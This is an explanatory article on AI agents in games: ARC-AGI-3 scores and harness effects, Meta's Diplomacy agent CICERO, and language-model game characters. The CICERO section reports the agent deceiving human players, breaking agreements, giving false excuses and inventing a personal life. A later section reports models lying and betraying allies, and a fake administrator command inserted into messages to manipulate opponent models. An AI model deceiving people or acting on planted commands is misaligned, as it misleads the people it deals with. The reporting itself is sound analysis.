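Unlike Pokémon, ARC-AGI-3 has no walkthroughs for its test games. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes 135 small puzzle games that the foundation's own studio made for the benchmark. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The game waits for each move, so reaction speed doesn't matter.

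Nobody tells the player of an ARC-AGI-3 game what the keys do or how to win. The designers also left out letters, numbers, recognisable objects such as flowers, and conventions such as green for "go". The games rely only on ideas that people grasp very early, such as that objects persist, that things can be inside other things, and that some objects pursue goals. The first level is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

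Suppose a level shows a small shape, a larger outline and a row of coloured squares. The player might press one key and see the shape rotate, press another and see it move, then guess that it has to fit inside the outline. If nothing happens when it fits, the colour may also have to match. The games test grounding directly because the player has to work all of this out from the grid alone, and a model can't succeed by recalling what Pokémon or kitchens are like.

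The foundation published 25 of the games and kept 110 private, in two sets of 55. It tests commercial models on one of these, the semi-private set. The private games are harder than the public ones and of a different kind, so tuning an agent to the public games helps less on the private ones.

### Counting moves

An agent that tries every key in every situation might eventually win without understanding much. ARC-AGI-3 therefore compares the number of actions the agent took on each level, $a$, with a human baseline, $h$. The score for a completed level is

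$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2,$$

with a little extra credit for beating the baseline. A level that the agent doesn't complete scores zero. An agent that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25 percent for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1 percent. Reasoning doesn't count as an action, however long it takes.

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, their weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which add up to 15. Suppose an agent matches the baseline on level 1, takes twice as many actions on levels 2 and 3, and then gets stuck. Its score for the game is

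$$\frac{1 \times 1 + 2 \times 0.25 + 3 \times 0.25}{15} = 15\%.$$

The final score is the average over all games. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 percent. Completing only the first level of every game at human speed would have scored $1/15$, or 6.7 percent, so even the best models were not completing the tutorial levels both reliably and efficiently.

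To save money, the foundation stops an agent that uses five times as many actions as the human median on a level. It considers the effect on scores negligible, because such a solution would earn at most about 4 percent for that level. But levels come in order, so an agent stopped on level 2 also loses the chance to do better on levels 3 to 5, which make up most of the score.

Humans can solve 100 percent of the games in the sense that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. The foundation excluded games that didn't meet this threshold. A typical person wouldn't necessarily finish them all, and OpenAI estimates from the official logs that the average tester would score 48 percent on the public games.

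### Stating a rule and acting on it

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 replays along with the models' reasoning. Coding agents did the first analysis, and people checked the findings. Both models had scored below 0.5%.

Most often, a model noticed what an action did but didn't work out what the action was for. In one game, the player has to turn a bucket and dip it in paint to reproduce a target picture. Claude Opus 4.7 knew by its fourth step that one key turned the container, and by its sixth that another poured or dipped the paint. It never worked out that it had to combine the two actions, and it scored zero.

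The models also mistook new games for Tetris, Frogger, Pong or Breakout, and wasted actions testing rules from those games. This is the same kind of mistake as Gemini's search for the Tea, except that no version of the new games had ever followed the rules the models tested.

Completing a level could make the agent more confident in a false belief. In another game, Opus 4.7 wrongly believed that clicking moved its character instantly to the place it clicked, but it still completed the first level in 37 actions. This success was weak evidence for the belief, because the agent could complete the level even though the belief was false. On the second level, which required it to match shapes and push them, Opus 4.7 relied on the same belief with more confidence and never recovered.

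GPT-5.5 had a different weakness. In a game about mirrored movement, it correctly described the mirror effect but didn't act on it, and went on to consider Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi without settling on anything. *BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024), an earlier benchmark of six games, found a clearer case of this problem in the dungeon game NetHack. Models often left the dungeon soon after starting, which ends the game, even though they correctly described this consequence when asked separately. *BALROG* calls this the "knowing-doing gap".

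*BALROG* and another benchmark, *lmgame-Bench* (2025), also varied what the harness supplied. In *BALROG*, several models did worse when they received images as well as text. *lmgame-Bench* concluded that connecting a model directly to a game is a poor test, partly because models' visual perception is fragile, and added modules for perception and memory. Both benchmarks tested models that are now old, so the sizes of these effects have probably changed.

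The harness may have contributed to GPT-5.5's indecision, because it deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. ARC Prize attributed the indecision to the model.

### What the harness deleted

A reasoning model writes a long private text before its visible reply. In ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, this text stays available to the model on later turns. On ARC-AGI-3, the harness kept only the visible reply, so the model could see its past moves and brief notes but not the reasoning behind them.

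Suppose the model works out in its private reasoning that the bucket must face left before being dipped, but replies with only the name of a key. On the next turn, its context includes the key press but not the reason for it, so the model has to work out the reason again and may well reach a different conclusion.

The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, only about 42 grids fit within that limit. A person takes about 50 actions to finish one level of a public game, so the harness could drop the start of a level before the model reached the end.

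In July 2026, OpenAI changed both settings and ran GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games. The new harness kept the private reasoning and used compaction, which summarises the model's history when it gets too long, instead of deleting old messages. The score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, and it doesn't report the effect of each setting separately. Still, neither setting contains information about the games, so the gain must have come from letting the model use what it had already worked out.

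### Astra's two scores

Scores on the semi-private games rose quickly during 2026, and those from March are now out of date. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8 percent, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports 30.16 percent for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July. On 3 September, ARC Prize published two sets of results for GPT-6 Astra, one for each harness.

The Standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and lets it choose which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's private reasoning between moves and uses compaction, much as OpenAI had recommended. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it answers.

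| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost in thousands of dollars, Standard | Cost in thousands of dollars, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 26 | 17 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 37 | 18 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 41 | 19 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 48 | 19 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 38 | 21 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 50 | 23 |

The better harness was also cheaper at every setting, and with it the amount of reasoning hardly affected the score. Astra scored 96.7 percent with reasoning turned off, 34 points more than its best result on the Standard harness.

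On the Standard harness, Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little. ARC Prize doesn't explain this. One possibility is that with reasoning turned off, the model works through the problem in its visible reply, which the harness keeps, whereas with a little reasoning it does this in private and the work is lost. With more effort, it may reason well enough on each move to make up for losing its earlier reasoning.

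With the Standard harness, Astra wrote very compact notes. In one, it recorded that on turn 5 the player was at (24, 20), carrying nothing and facing west. In others, it listed the coordinates of each control and the order in which to use them. Such notes are useful evidence of grounding because anyone can compare them with the grid.

Astra went further in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it write and run programs. For a maze with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, added rules for combat and moving patrols, and wrote another program to compare its predictions with what happened. Opus 4.7 lacked this last step when it kept its false theory about clicking. The comparison lets the agent find out that a rule is wrong before relying on it for a whole level.

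### Which figure measures the model?

OpenAI announced Astra with a score of 99.9 percent, and many reports, including TNW's own earlier coverage, compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two scores came from different harnesses as well as different models. On the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8 percent for Sol to 62.7 percent for Astra.

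ARC Prize's case for the Standard harness is that it is the same for every company's model and contains everything needed to solve the games. The foundation believes a future system with general intelligence should be able to decide for itself what to write down. When the benchmark came out, the foundation also pointed to an experiment. It had hired researchers to build harnesses while looking at three public games, then tested these harnesses on the rest. In one game, a harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0 to 97.1 percent. In another, the model scored zero with and without it. The foundation concluded that such harnesses measure the cleverness of their designers.

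That argument is convincing for a harness with built-in strategies, but it doesn't apply to the Provider Adapter, which contains no strategy for any game. TNW notes that the adapter uses documented features available to any developer. The human baseline also supports using the adapter, because the people who set it could remember their thinking from one move to the next and did not have to start each move from their written notes.

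The result with the Provider Adapter is the better guide to whether Astra can learn an unfamiliar game as efficiently as a person. At maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels. The Standard harness is a narrower test of how well the model plays when it can keep only what it writes down. That result is still useful because researchers can read those notes but can't read the private reasoning that the adapter preserves.

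Astra scored much higher than Sol with either kind of harness. The gap was about 55 points when the harness deleted private reasoning. When the harness kept it, Sol scored 38.3 percent on the public games and Astra scored 98.6 percent on the harder semi-private ones, a gap of about 60 points. This second comparison is rough because OpenAI ran Sol itself and the models played different games, though the harder games should have lowered Astra's score.

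The foundation now reports both figures for new models, though in April it said its official leaderboard would use no harness. It says it is not claiming that Astra is a general intelligence, because the games are small and closed, with fixed rules and a definite goal.

### Other harnesses, other models

Claude Opus 5, like Astra, reached nearly 100 percent with help. It scored 30.16 percent on the Standard harness, but TNW reports that it cleared every level with a harness Nvidia built, and Strands Agents claims that it scored 99.95 percent with the Strands harness.

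Claims like these are hard to judge without knowing which games the agent played. Agno, another company that makes agent software, reports 96 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol in one run, far above the 38.3 percent that OpenAI obtained. Agno says all its scores are for the public games, which are easier and which anyone can study while building a harness. The scores are therefore weaker evidence than Astra's 99.9 percent, which ARC Prize itself measured on games that the public can't see.

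### Changing one instruction

Most of these comparisons change several parts of the harness at once. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, Rodionov (2026) tried a much smaller change, to the agent's instructions. His agent used Codex and had the same code and tools for ARC-AGI-3, a set of mazes and ordinary command-line work. He instructed the first version to continue until the task was complete, and the second to stop and report back whenever anything was unclear.

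A simple script answered these reports, and it only reminded the agent of the goal and told it to carry on. Even so, the second version scored between 1.37 and 7.29 points higher on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, depending on the model and its reasoning effort. It also did better in seven of eight comparisons on the mazes, which Rodionov had not used to choose the instruction. Results on command-line tasks did not change consistently.

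The second version also cost more, so it may have done better because the model reasoned for longer. Rodionov acknowledges that his experiments can't distinguish this explanation from better use of the information. Each result is also an average of only two or three runs.

Rodionov then looked at why an agent built specifically for ARC-AGI-3 still did better than his general one. The specialised agent had no extra information about the rules of the games, but its software organised its observations and controlled when it restarted a level. Rodionov moved only the restarts into the general agent's script, so the agent had to report when it lost and the script then restarted the level. The general agent already had written instructions on when to restart, but having the script do it closed roughly 34 to 60 percent of the gap.

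More experience didn't always help. In the mazes, Rodionov let the agent solve seven tutorials with an open map before the real test. Agents using GPT-5.5 then did worse than agents that hadn't practiced. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the tutorials helped at one level of reasoning effort and had small, mixed effects at a higher one.

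## CICERO: tying what an agent says to what it plans

The Gemini agents in Minecraft gained nothing when they told their teammates something false, but in the board game Diplomacy a false message can help a player a great deal, because players negotiate with their rivals. In 2022 Meta introduced CICERO, an agent that played Diplomacy at a human level and negotiated in ordinary English. Meta tried to control what CICERO said by making it write each message from an explicit plan of its next moves.

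### Private talks, simultaneous moves

Diplomacy takes place on a map of Europe just before the First World War. Seven players command armies and fleets and compete for 34 supply centres, and a player who captures 18 of them wins outright. Each turn, players negotiate privately in pairs, and then everyone submits orders at the same time. A unit can stay put, move to a neighbouring region or support another unit, including another player's. If two units with equal support try to enter the same region, neither gets in, so players rarely advance far without help.

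If England agrees to support a German fleet into Sweden, the rules don't hold either side to the agreement. Germany can send the fleet against England in Norway instead, and England finds out only when the orders are revealed.

Programs have mastered chess and Go by playing against copies of themselves, but this works less well in games where players need allies. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, explain that an agent trained this way can settle on habits that human players don't share, or even on a language that people can't read. They therefore started with about 125,000 games that people had played on webDiplomacy, about 40,000 of which included messages.

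### The plan comes before the message

CICERO's planner predicts what each player is likely to do and chooses CICERO's own move. It then passes an "intent" to a language model with 2.7 billion parameters. An intent is a set of planned moves for CICERO and the player it is writing to. If CICERO is playing Italy and the intent has Italy moving into Bulgaria with Austria's support, the language model might ask Austria for that support. Several filters then discard messages that are nonsensical, contradict the intent or would hurt CICERO's position.

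For its own part of the intent, CICERO used the move it planned to make that turn. Bakhtin and colleagues say this maximises honesty, at the risk of telling an opponent where an attack will come. For the other player's part, CICERO chose the move that was best for itself among those the player might plausibly make.

The intent also included moves for later turns, but these came from a model that imitated human players, not from the planner. CICERO's statements about next year were therefore based on a guess at what a person might do.

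### Staying close to human play

To plan, CICERO has to predict how people will act. A single message can easily mislead a network trained in the obvious way, on recorded games, to predict a player's orders from the board and the conversation. *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) describes a position in which such a network gave a probability of about 94 percent that England would convoy an army to Norway. The researchers then added a message from Russia thanking England for agreeing to convoy the army to Belgium, although England had agreed to nothing. The network now gave Belgium 85 percent. It had probably learned that thanks accompany agreements, because people seldom thank each other for agreements that don't exist.

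CICERO's planner corrects such predictions by also considering how much each move would benefit the player. It uses a method called piKL, from Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*. The rule at its centre is

$$\pi(a) \propto \tau(a)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{Q(a)}{\lambda}\right).$$

Here $a$ is an action, a complete set of orders for one player's units, and $\pi(a)$ is the probability that the player chooses it. The anchor policy $\tau(a)$ is the probability that the network trained on human games gives to the action. $Q(a)$ is the action's expected value to the player, given what the others are likely to do, and $\lambda$ is a positive number called the anchor strength. The sign $\propto$ means the planner rescales the results to sum to 1.

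The rule comes from a trade-off. Among all possible policies, it gives the one that maximises

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a) \;-\; \lambda \sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)}.$$

The first sum is the player's expected value. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy departs from human play, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty for departing.

Suppose a player has two moves. People choose the first 80 percent of the time, but the second is worth one point more.

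| | $\tau$ | $Q$ | Product at $\lambda = 1$ | Policy | Product at $\lambda = 0.25$ | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual move | 0.8 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.07 |
| Better move | 0.2 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 10.92 | 0.93 |

With $\lambda = 1$, the planner still assigns the usual move a probability above 50 percent, but with $\lambda = 0.25$, it assigns the better move a probability of 93 percent.

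The value of a move depends on what the other players do, and they are also adapting. CICERO therefore runs 256 rounds of this calculation with each opponent, revising its own policy and the opponent's. It draws $\lambda$ from a range of values in each round to allow for both players who follow habit and players who take whatever gains they can.

The conversation affects planning through $\tau$. In one example, CICERO, playing France, offers England a truce. If England accepts, the planner predicts that England will withdraw and pulls back France's fleet. If England refuses, the planner orders an attack on Edinburgh. If England accepts on condition that France leave two regions, CICERO withdraws the fleet but keeps its armies in place, because moving them would expose France to attack.

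$\lambda$ controls how much better a move must be before the planner predicts that a player will depart from normal human play. It doesn't control honesty. The language model writes from whichever move the planner chooses, friendly or treacherous. $\lambda$ also can't make up for bad value estimates, and a small $\lambda$ gives them more influence.

### Learning intents from other people's messages

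Players on webDiplomacy wrote 12.9 million messages but did not record what they were planning when they wrote them. Meta's researchers could not infer these plans directly from the orders each player submitted at the end of the turn, because the player might have lied or changed plans after writing.

They instead trained a second model to work out, from the board and the conversation so far, which moves a message was about. To make this model treat the message as settled, they added an invented exchange in which both players say they have entered those orders. They also removed the 5 percent of turns that looked most dishonest, using a language model to estimate how likely a player was to begin the next turn with a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn".

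Brown and colleagues checked the result on 194 messages they labelled by hand. The basic model's predictions contained the labelled orders 77 percent of the time. This rose to 87 percent when they started from a model already trained on Diplomacy conversations, to 93 percent with the invented agreements, and to 97 percent without the dishonest turns.

This labelling matters for honesty. If a player promised to move to Sweden and then attacked Norway, the label would usually be Sweden. The language model therefore learned from examples in which the message matched the labelled intent, even when the player was lying.

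### Did the messages match the plan?

Two expert players, both members of the research team, rated messages in 126 situations without knowing which version of the model had written them.

| Version of the language model | Fits the board | Fits the plan | High quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 62% | 76% | 21% |
| With the state of the game | 84% | 83% | 29% |
| With the state of the game and intents | 87% | 93% | 37% |

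Intents evidently helped, but about nine of the 126 messages still didn't fit the plan. A filter was meant to catch such messages by checking whether a message made CICERO's planned move seem less likely. In a test with 1,013 messages, 20 of which contradicted their intents, the filter caught 13 of the contradictions, or 65 percent. It also discarded 24 percent of the other 993 messages. The 65 percent is a rough estimate because the test included only 20 contradictions.

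Another filter was meant to stop CICERO from revealing its attacks. It predicted how the recipient would respond to each candidate message and dropped those that lowered CICERO's expected score. This limits how honest CICERO can be said to be, since a player who is told only the harmless part of a plan can be misled without reading anything false.

It is less clear that intents helped CICERO win. In simulated games against six bots that imitated people, it scored 32.0 percent with intents and 35.5 percent without them. Removing intents also meant switching off the filters, so CICERO sent more messages, and these bots responded to friendly messages almost regardless of content. Brown and colleagues reasonably conclude that such games are a poor test of dialogue.

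### Forty games online

From August to October 2022, CICERO played 40 games in an online league with five minutes of negotiation per turn. A player's score depended on the square of the number of supply centres they held at the end. CICERO's average score was 25.8 percent, compared with 12.4 percent for its 82 opponents. It ranked in the top 10 percent of players with more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five. The leader of that group averaged 35 percent over 11 games.

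The website had told its users that it took part in AI research, but the players didn't know that a particular opponent was a machine until the study was over. No messages during the games suggested that anybody suspected a machine was playing. Bakhtin and colleagues think time pressure helped, because people in a hurry make mistakes like the machine's.

The score doesn't show how much negotiation helped CICERO. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) had copies of CICERO play 180 games against one another, with three of the seven able to send messages. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 supply centres. The best form of communication added 0.2, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Copies of CICERO may need to talk less than people do, since they already plan alike, but the result suggests that much of its strength was tactical.

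### A true message and a new plan

CICERO recalculated its plan whenever it sent or received a message, and at the end of the turn it played the latest version. Suppose it is playing Germany and truthfully tells England that it plans to move its fleet to Sweden. Then a message from France makes an attack on Denmark look likely, and CICERO sends the fleet to Denmark instead. England wastes its own move supporting an advance into Sweden that doesn't happen.

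A person in this position could warn England. CICERO might too, but a change of plan didn't prompt it to write, because the model that controlled when messages were sent received the conversation and the board but had no access to the plan.

A promise did have a small effect on CICERO's choice of move, because it raised the probability of the promised move under $\tau$. CICERO played the action with the highest value of

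$$Q(a) + \lambda \log \tau(a), \qquad \lambda = 0.003.$$

If $\tau$ were 0.90 for the promised move and 0.01 for an attack on the ally (both numbers are invented), the promised move would have an advantage of $0.003 \times \ln 90 \approx 0.0135$. $Q$ is a share of the final score, so CICERO would attack if doing so raised its expected share by more than about 1.4 percentage points. Writing a message from the current plan can make it accurate when CICERO sends it, but such a weak penalty does little to make CICERO keep its promise afterwards.

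### Was CICERO honest?

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that the planner controlled CICERO's dialogue so that it was "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, also quote a stronger claim from Meta, that CICERO would "never intentionally backstab" its allies. They found several cases in the published games that seem to contradict both claims.

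In the most serious case, CICERO was playing France. It agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England that it would help if anybody invaded there. Once England believed this, CICERO told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception, and they are right that a change of plan can't explain it, since the arrangement with Germany came first. CICERO's design may explain it, because the promise to England was conditional, whereas the planner supplied only CICERO's own move for the current turn. A conditional promise could therefore pass the filters without any plan to keep it.

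In another case, CICERO agreed with England to keep a zone free of troops, but soon proposed to Germany that the two of them attack England. It also broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia. When the Russian player asked why, CICERO replied that it had expected Russia to attack first. This reply is weak evidence of the real cause, because Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that intents gave them little control over how CICERO explained its actions.

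CICERO also once went offline for ten minutes and told another player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. An intent contains only moves, so it did not constrain this statement. The language model invented details about its personal life because its training messages often mentioned such details. Brown and colleagues knew this and had blocked about 100 words and phrases to reduce the problem.

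Part of the disagreement is about what counts as deception. Meta's claim rests on how CICERO produced its messages. Park and colleagues look at whether a system regularly creates false beliefs while pursuing some other goal, and don't require it to have intentions. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) takes a similar view. It accepts that the developers aimed for honesty, but classifies CICERO as deceptive because of what it led other players to believe. On that definition, the filter that hid hostile plans is evidence of deception even when every sentence was true.

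Park and colleagues chose striking examples, which can show that CICERO sometimes misled people, but not how often. Wongkamjan and colleagues tried to measure the frequency in 24 games with human players who knew that some of their opponents were bots. CICERO won 20 of the games. A program extracted the moves that players committed to in their messages and compared them with the players' final orders.

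| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments detected | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CICERO to a human | 6,960 | 53 | 0.8% |
| CICERO to CICERO | 13,319 | 77 | 0.6% |
| Human to CICERO | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% |
| Human to human | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% |

Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that humans were more deceptive than CICERO. However, they compare rates per message, and CICERO wrote about twice as many messages as a human player. Dividing the detected cases of deception by the number of players gives nearly equal figures, about 1.3 per game for CICERO and 1.4 for humans.

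The detector was also unreliable. Only 51 percent of the cases it flagged were real, and it found 71 percent of the real ones. It counted unannounced changes of plan as broken commitments but missed betrayals of a general alliance. It also looked back only as far as the previous message. It would probably have missed the deception over the North Sea.

The human players, however, marked 14.4 percent of CICERO's messages as lies, twice the rate for messages from other people. But they were poor judges, spotting only five of the 45 lies that people admitted telling another human. They may have distrusted CICERO because they recognised it as a bot, which they got better at as a game went on.

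The evidence supports a limited version of Meta's claim. CICERO usually described its current plan accurately and broke specific commitments about as often as people did. The stronger claim, that it would never betray an ally on purpose, holds only if "on purpose" refers to something the planner didn't represent.

### Playing without a planner

General-purpose language models can now play the full game of Diplomacy with no training on it and no separate planner. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, by Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), the same model negotiates and writes the orders. The harness describes the board in text, including the nearest enemies and supply centres for each unit, and lists the legal moves. Each model has a private diary and a record of which players it regards as friends or enemies.

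Each model in the comparison played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a model with 24 billion parameters. Larger models generally did better. The game rejected between 6 and 14 percent of orders as invalid, even though the prompt listed the legal ones. The models tested date from mid-2025, so newer ones may well make fewer of these mistakes.

Instructions had a large effect on how the models played. With a mildly worded prompt, Mistral-Small, another 24-billion-parameter model, ordered its units to hold (stay in place) 45.8 percent of the time, down from 58.9 percent originally. A more forceful version reduced this to 40.8 percent, and the last one, which included a warning that holding meant a "0% WIN RATE", reduced it to 24.1 percent. Devstral-Small won nine of ten games with the last prompt, compared with three of ten before. That prompt also added examples of how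 to write support orders, so its aggressive tone may not be the only cause of the improvement.

In a separate experiment, Duffy and colleagues tested how instructions affect negotiation. Turkey's six opponents, all controlled by Mistral-Small, regarded it as an enemy, and the researchers told the model playing Turkey to win them over in a particular way. Lying and apologising worked much better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. Inserting a fake administrator command into the message succeeded about as often as the best of these approaches and improved relations more than twice as much. Mistral-Small had not been warned about such commands, and other models may be harder to manipulate. But an agent that negotiates in free text has to read its opponents' messages, any of which may contain instructions.

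Duffy and colleagues report that the models made promises, schemed and betrayed allies without being trained to. When they compared four models for aggressive language and reliability as allies, some behaved very differently against stronger opponents. How well a model keeps its word with weak players may therefore be a poor predictor of what it will do against strong ones.

Good relations may also restrain a model. OpenAI's o3 stayed on friendly terms with the other players even as its army grew, whereas Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2 did not. Their scores were statistically indistinguishable in games with negotiation, but o3 was clearly ahead in games without it. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3 had been reluctant to take territory from its allies. Kimi-K2 might also have gained more from negotiating, and the scores don't distinguish the two explanations.

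Without a planner, a model's promises are harder to check before it sends them. CICERO's software could compare a message with a list of intended moves. The closest equivalent in the newer harness is the diary, which a researcher can read, but the model doesn't have to follow it when it writes its orders. Researchers have also looked for signs of deception in models' activations, using social deduction games in which some players have to hide their roles.

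## Game characters: keeping a role when players can say anything

CICERO's software could compare each message with a list of planned moves. A shopkeeper or villain who chats with players has a role but no such list. These are non-player characters (NPCs), which the game's software controls, and writers have traditionally scripted every line they can speak. An NPC that uses a language model can answer anything a player says, so its designers need another way to keep it in its role.

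### Twenty-five characters in a small town

In an influential early attempt, *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-3.5 to run 25 characters in Smallville, a small town with a café, a pharmacy and a college dorm. Each character began with a one-paragraph description. John Lin's described him as a pharmacist who loves to help people, is married to a professor and likes to discuss local politics with a colleague.

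The software split this paragraph into separate statements and put them in the character's memory stream, a dated list that also records what the character sees, says and does. The stream soon became too long for the model's input, so before each decision the software picked out the memories with the highest scores:

$$\text{score} = \text{recency} + \text{importance} + \text{relevance}.$$

Recency starts at 1 and falls by 0.5 percent for every hour of game time since the software last retrieved the memory. Importance is a number from 1 to 10 that the language model assigns when the memory is new, such as 2 for cleaning a room and 8 for asking a crush out on a date. Relevance measures how close the memory is in meaning to the current situation, using the cosine similarity between numerical representations of the two texts. The software rescales each score so that the lowest value among the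 memories becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, then adds the three with equal weight.

Suppose someone asks Isabella Rodriguez, who works at the café, what kind of party she is planning. The values below are invented. Across her stream, recency ranges from 0.786 to 1, importance from 1 to 9, and similarity from 0.1 to 0.9.

| Memory | Hours since retrieval | Recency | Importance | Similarity | Rescaled values | Score |
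|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning a party where everybody feels welcome | 40 | 0.818 | 8 | 0.8 | 0.150 + 0.875 + 0.875 | 1.90 |
| Wiping the counter | 1 | 0.995 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.977 + 0.125 + 0.250 | 1.35 |

The memory of the party scores higher although it is much older. Without the rescaling, importance would outweigh the other two values because its numbers are much larger.

A character's description is retrieved from the same stream as its other memories. The statement that John is a pharmacist has no special status in the retrieval formula over a remark he overheard. Each retrieval also makes a memory count as recent again, so a subject that keeps coming up stays recent. This suited Park and colleagues, who wanted the characters to change with experience. A studio that needs a villain to remain a villain would have to store part of the role where players can't add anything.

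The characters also drew conclusions from their memories two or three times a day, a process Park and colleagues call reflection. Whenever the importance scores of recent events added up to more than 150, the model took the latest 100 records, generated three questions about them and wrote conclusions, citing the records that supported each one. Without reflection, a student called Klaus chose to spend an hour with the neighbour he met most often, though only ever in passing, whereas with reflection he chose Maria, who was also absorbed in research.

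Planning kept a character's day coherent. The model outlined the day in five to eight parts, then divided each part into pieces of 5 to 15 minutes. When the model chose each action without a plan, a character named Klaus ate lunch at noon, at half past twelve and again at one.

Smallville is a weaker test of grounding than most of the games so far. In ALFWorld, the game determines what happens to a mug. Smallville's server kept track of places and objects, but the language model determined how an action changed an object, for example whether making espresso turned the coffee machine from "off" to "brewing coffee". The game therefore had no way to correct the model's mistakes about how a coffee machine works.

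### Believable but too agreeable

To test the design, Park and colleagues interviewed the characters after two days of game time. They asked, for instance, what a character would be doing at ten the next morning, or what it would do if its breakfast were burning. A hundred people each watched a replay of one character's life and ranked five sets of answers by how believable they were. The researchers then turned the rankings into scores using TrueSkill, a rating system developed from the one used in chess.

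| Source of the answers | Rating |
|---|---|
| Full design | 29.89 |
| Without reflection | 26.88 |
| Without reflection or planning | 25.64 |
| Human crowdworkers | 22.95 |
| Without any memory stream | 21.21 |

Each time the researchers removed a part of the design, the answers became less believable. The full design beat the human answers, but those came from ordinary crowdworkers, one for each character, whom the researchers chose as a basic standard rather than a measure of what a good writer could do. The paper reports a gap of eight standard deviations between the full design and the one without memories. Those standard deviations measure uncertainty about a rating, which shrinks as more people vote, so the figure shows that the gap is real but not how large it would seem to a player.

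The characters invented details. Isabella knew that a neighbour, Sam, was running for mayor, but added that he would make an announcement the next day, which nobody had told her. Yuriko described her neighbour Adam Smith as the author of *Wealth of Nations*, confusing him with the 18th-century economist. Gemini made the same kind of mistake when it searched for the Tea in Pokémon Blue, since in both cases the model's general knowledge overrode the facts of the game.

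The characters in Park and colleagues' simulation were also too polite and cooperative. Mei greeted her own husband formally and ended by saying it had been good to talk to him. Other characters, who weren't trying to talk Isabella out of her role, suggested that she turn her Valentine's Day party into a Shakespeare reading or a professional networking event. These ideas had little to do with her character, but she rarely said no, and she later claimed to be very interested in literature. Park and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests helpfully, may have caused this, but they didn't test a model without it. The explanation is plausible. If it is right, the training that makes a model a good assistant also makes it worse at playing stubborn characters.

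The party shows how loosely a designer controls such characters. The researchers gave Isabella the idea and let the news spread. By the end of two days, 12 other characters had heard about the party, and five of them came. Of the seven who didn't, three said they had conflicting commitments, and four said they were interested but had made no plan to come. Park and colleagues count the party as a success, and it was one for characters who act without a script. But a script is much more reliable if a game's plot depends on everybody being at the café at five o'clock.

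### A break-up in six exchanges

*An Appraisal-Based Chain-of-Emotion Architecture for Affective Language Model Game Agents* (Croissant, Schofield and colleagues, 2023) focuses on a character's emotions. Many psychologists think that emotions depend on appraisal, a person's judgement of what an event means for them. In the chain-of-emotion design, GPT-3.5 first writes a short description of how the character feels and why. The software stores this description with the conversation and includes both when it prompts the model for the character's reply.

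The researchers began with 42 multiple-choice questions about which emotion somebody would feel in a given situation. The model answered 24 correctly when it saw each question separately, 31 when its input also included the earlier questions and answers, and 35 when an example also showed it how to appraise the situation before choosing.

They then built a small game set in a café. The player has to break up with a long-term partner, Chibitea, within six exchanges, while Chibitea tries to keep the relationship going. Thirty people played three versions in varying order. The model received only the player's latest message in one version, the whole conversation in another, and both the whole conversation and the chain of emotions in the third. After each version, the players rated the character on 12 items. These are the average ratings for the three items on which the versions differed significantly.

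| Item | No memory | Conversation | Conversation and emotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The character's reactions were natural | 4.43 | 4.89 | 5.71 |
| The character reacted to the player's input | 5.43 | 6.29 | 6.54 |
| The character was sensitive to others' feelings | 5.14 | 5.39 | 6.25 |

This is weak evidence. The p-values for the three items were 0.03 and 0.04. With 12 items, a strict correction for multiple testing would require a value below about 0.004, and the paper mentions no correction. It also gives 6 as the highest possible rating, which can't be right because some averages are above 6. Still, the emotion version did best on seven of the eight items about believability and emotional intelligence, so the added step may well have helped a little.

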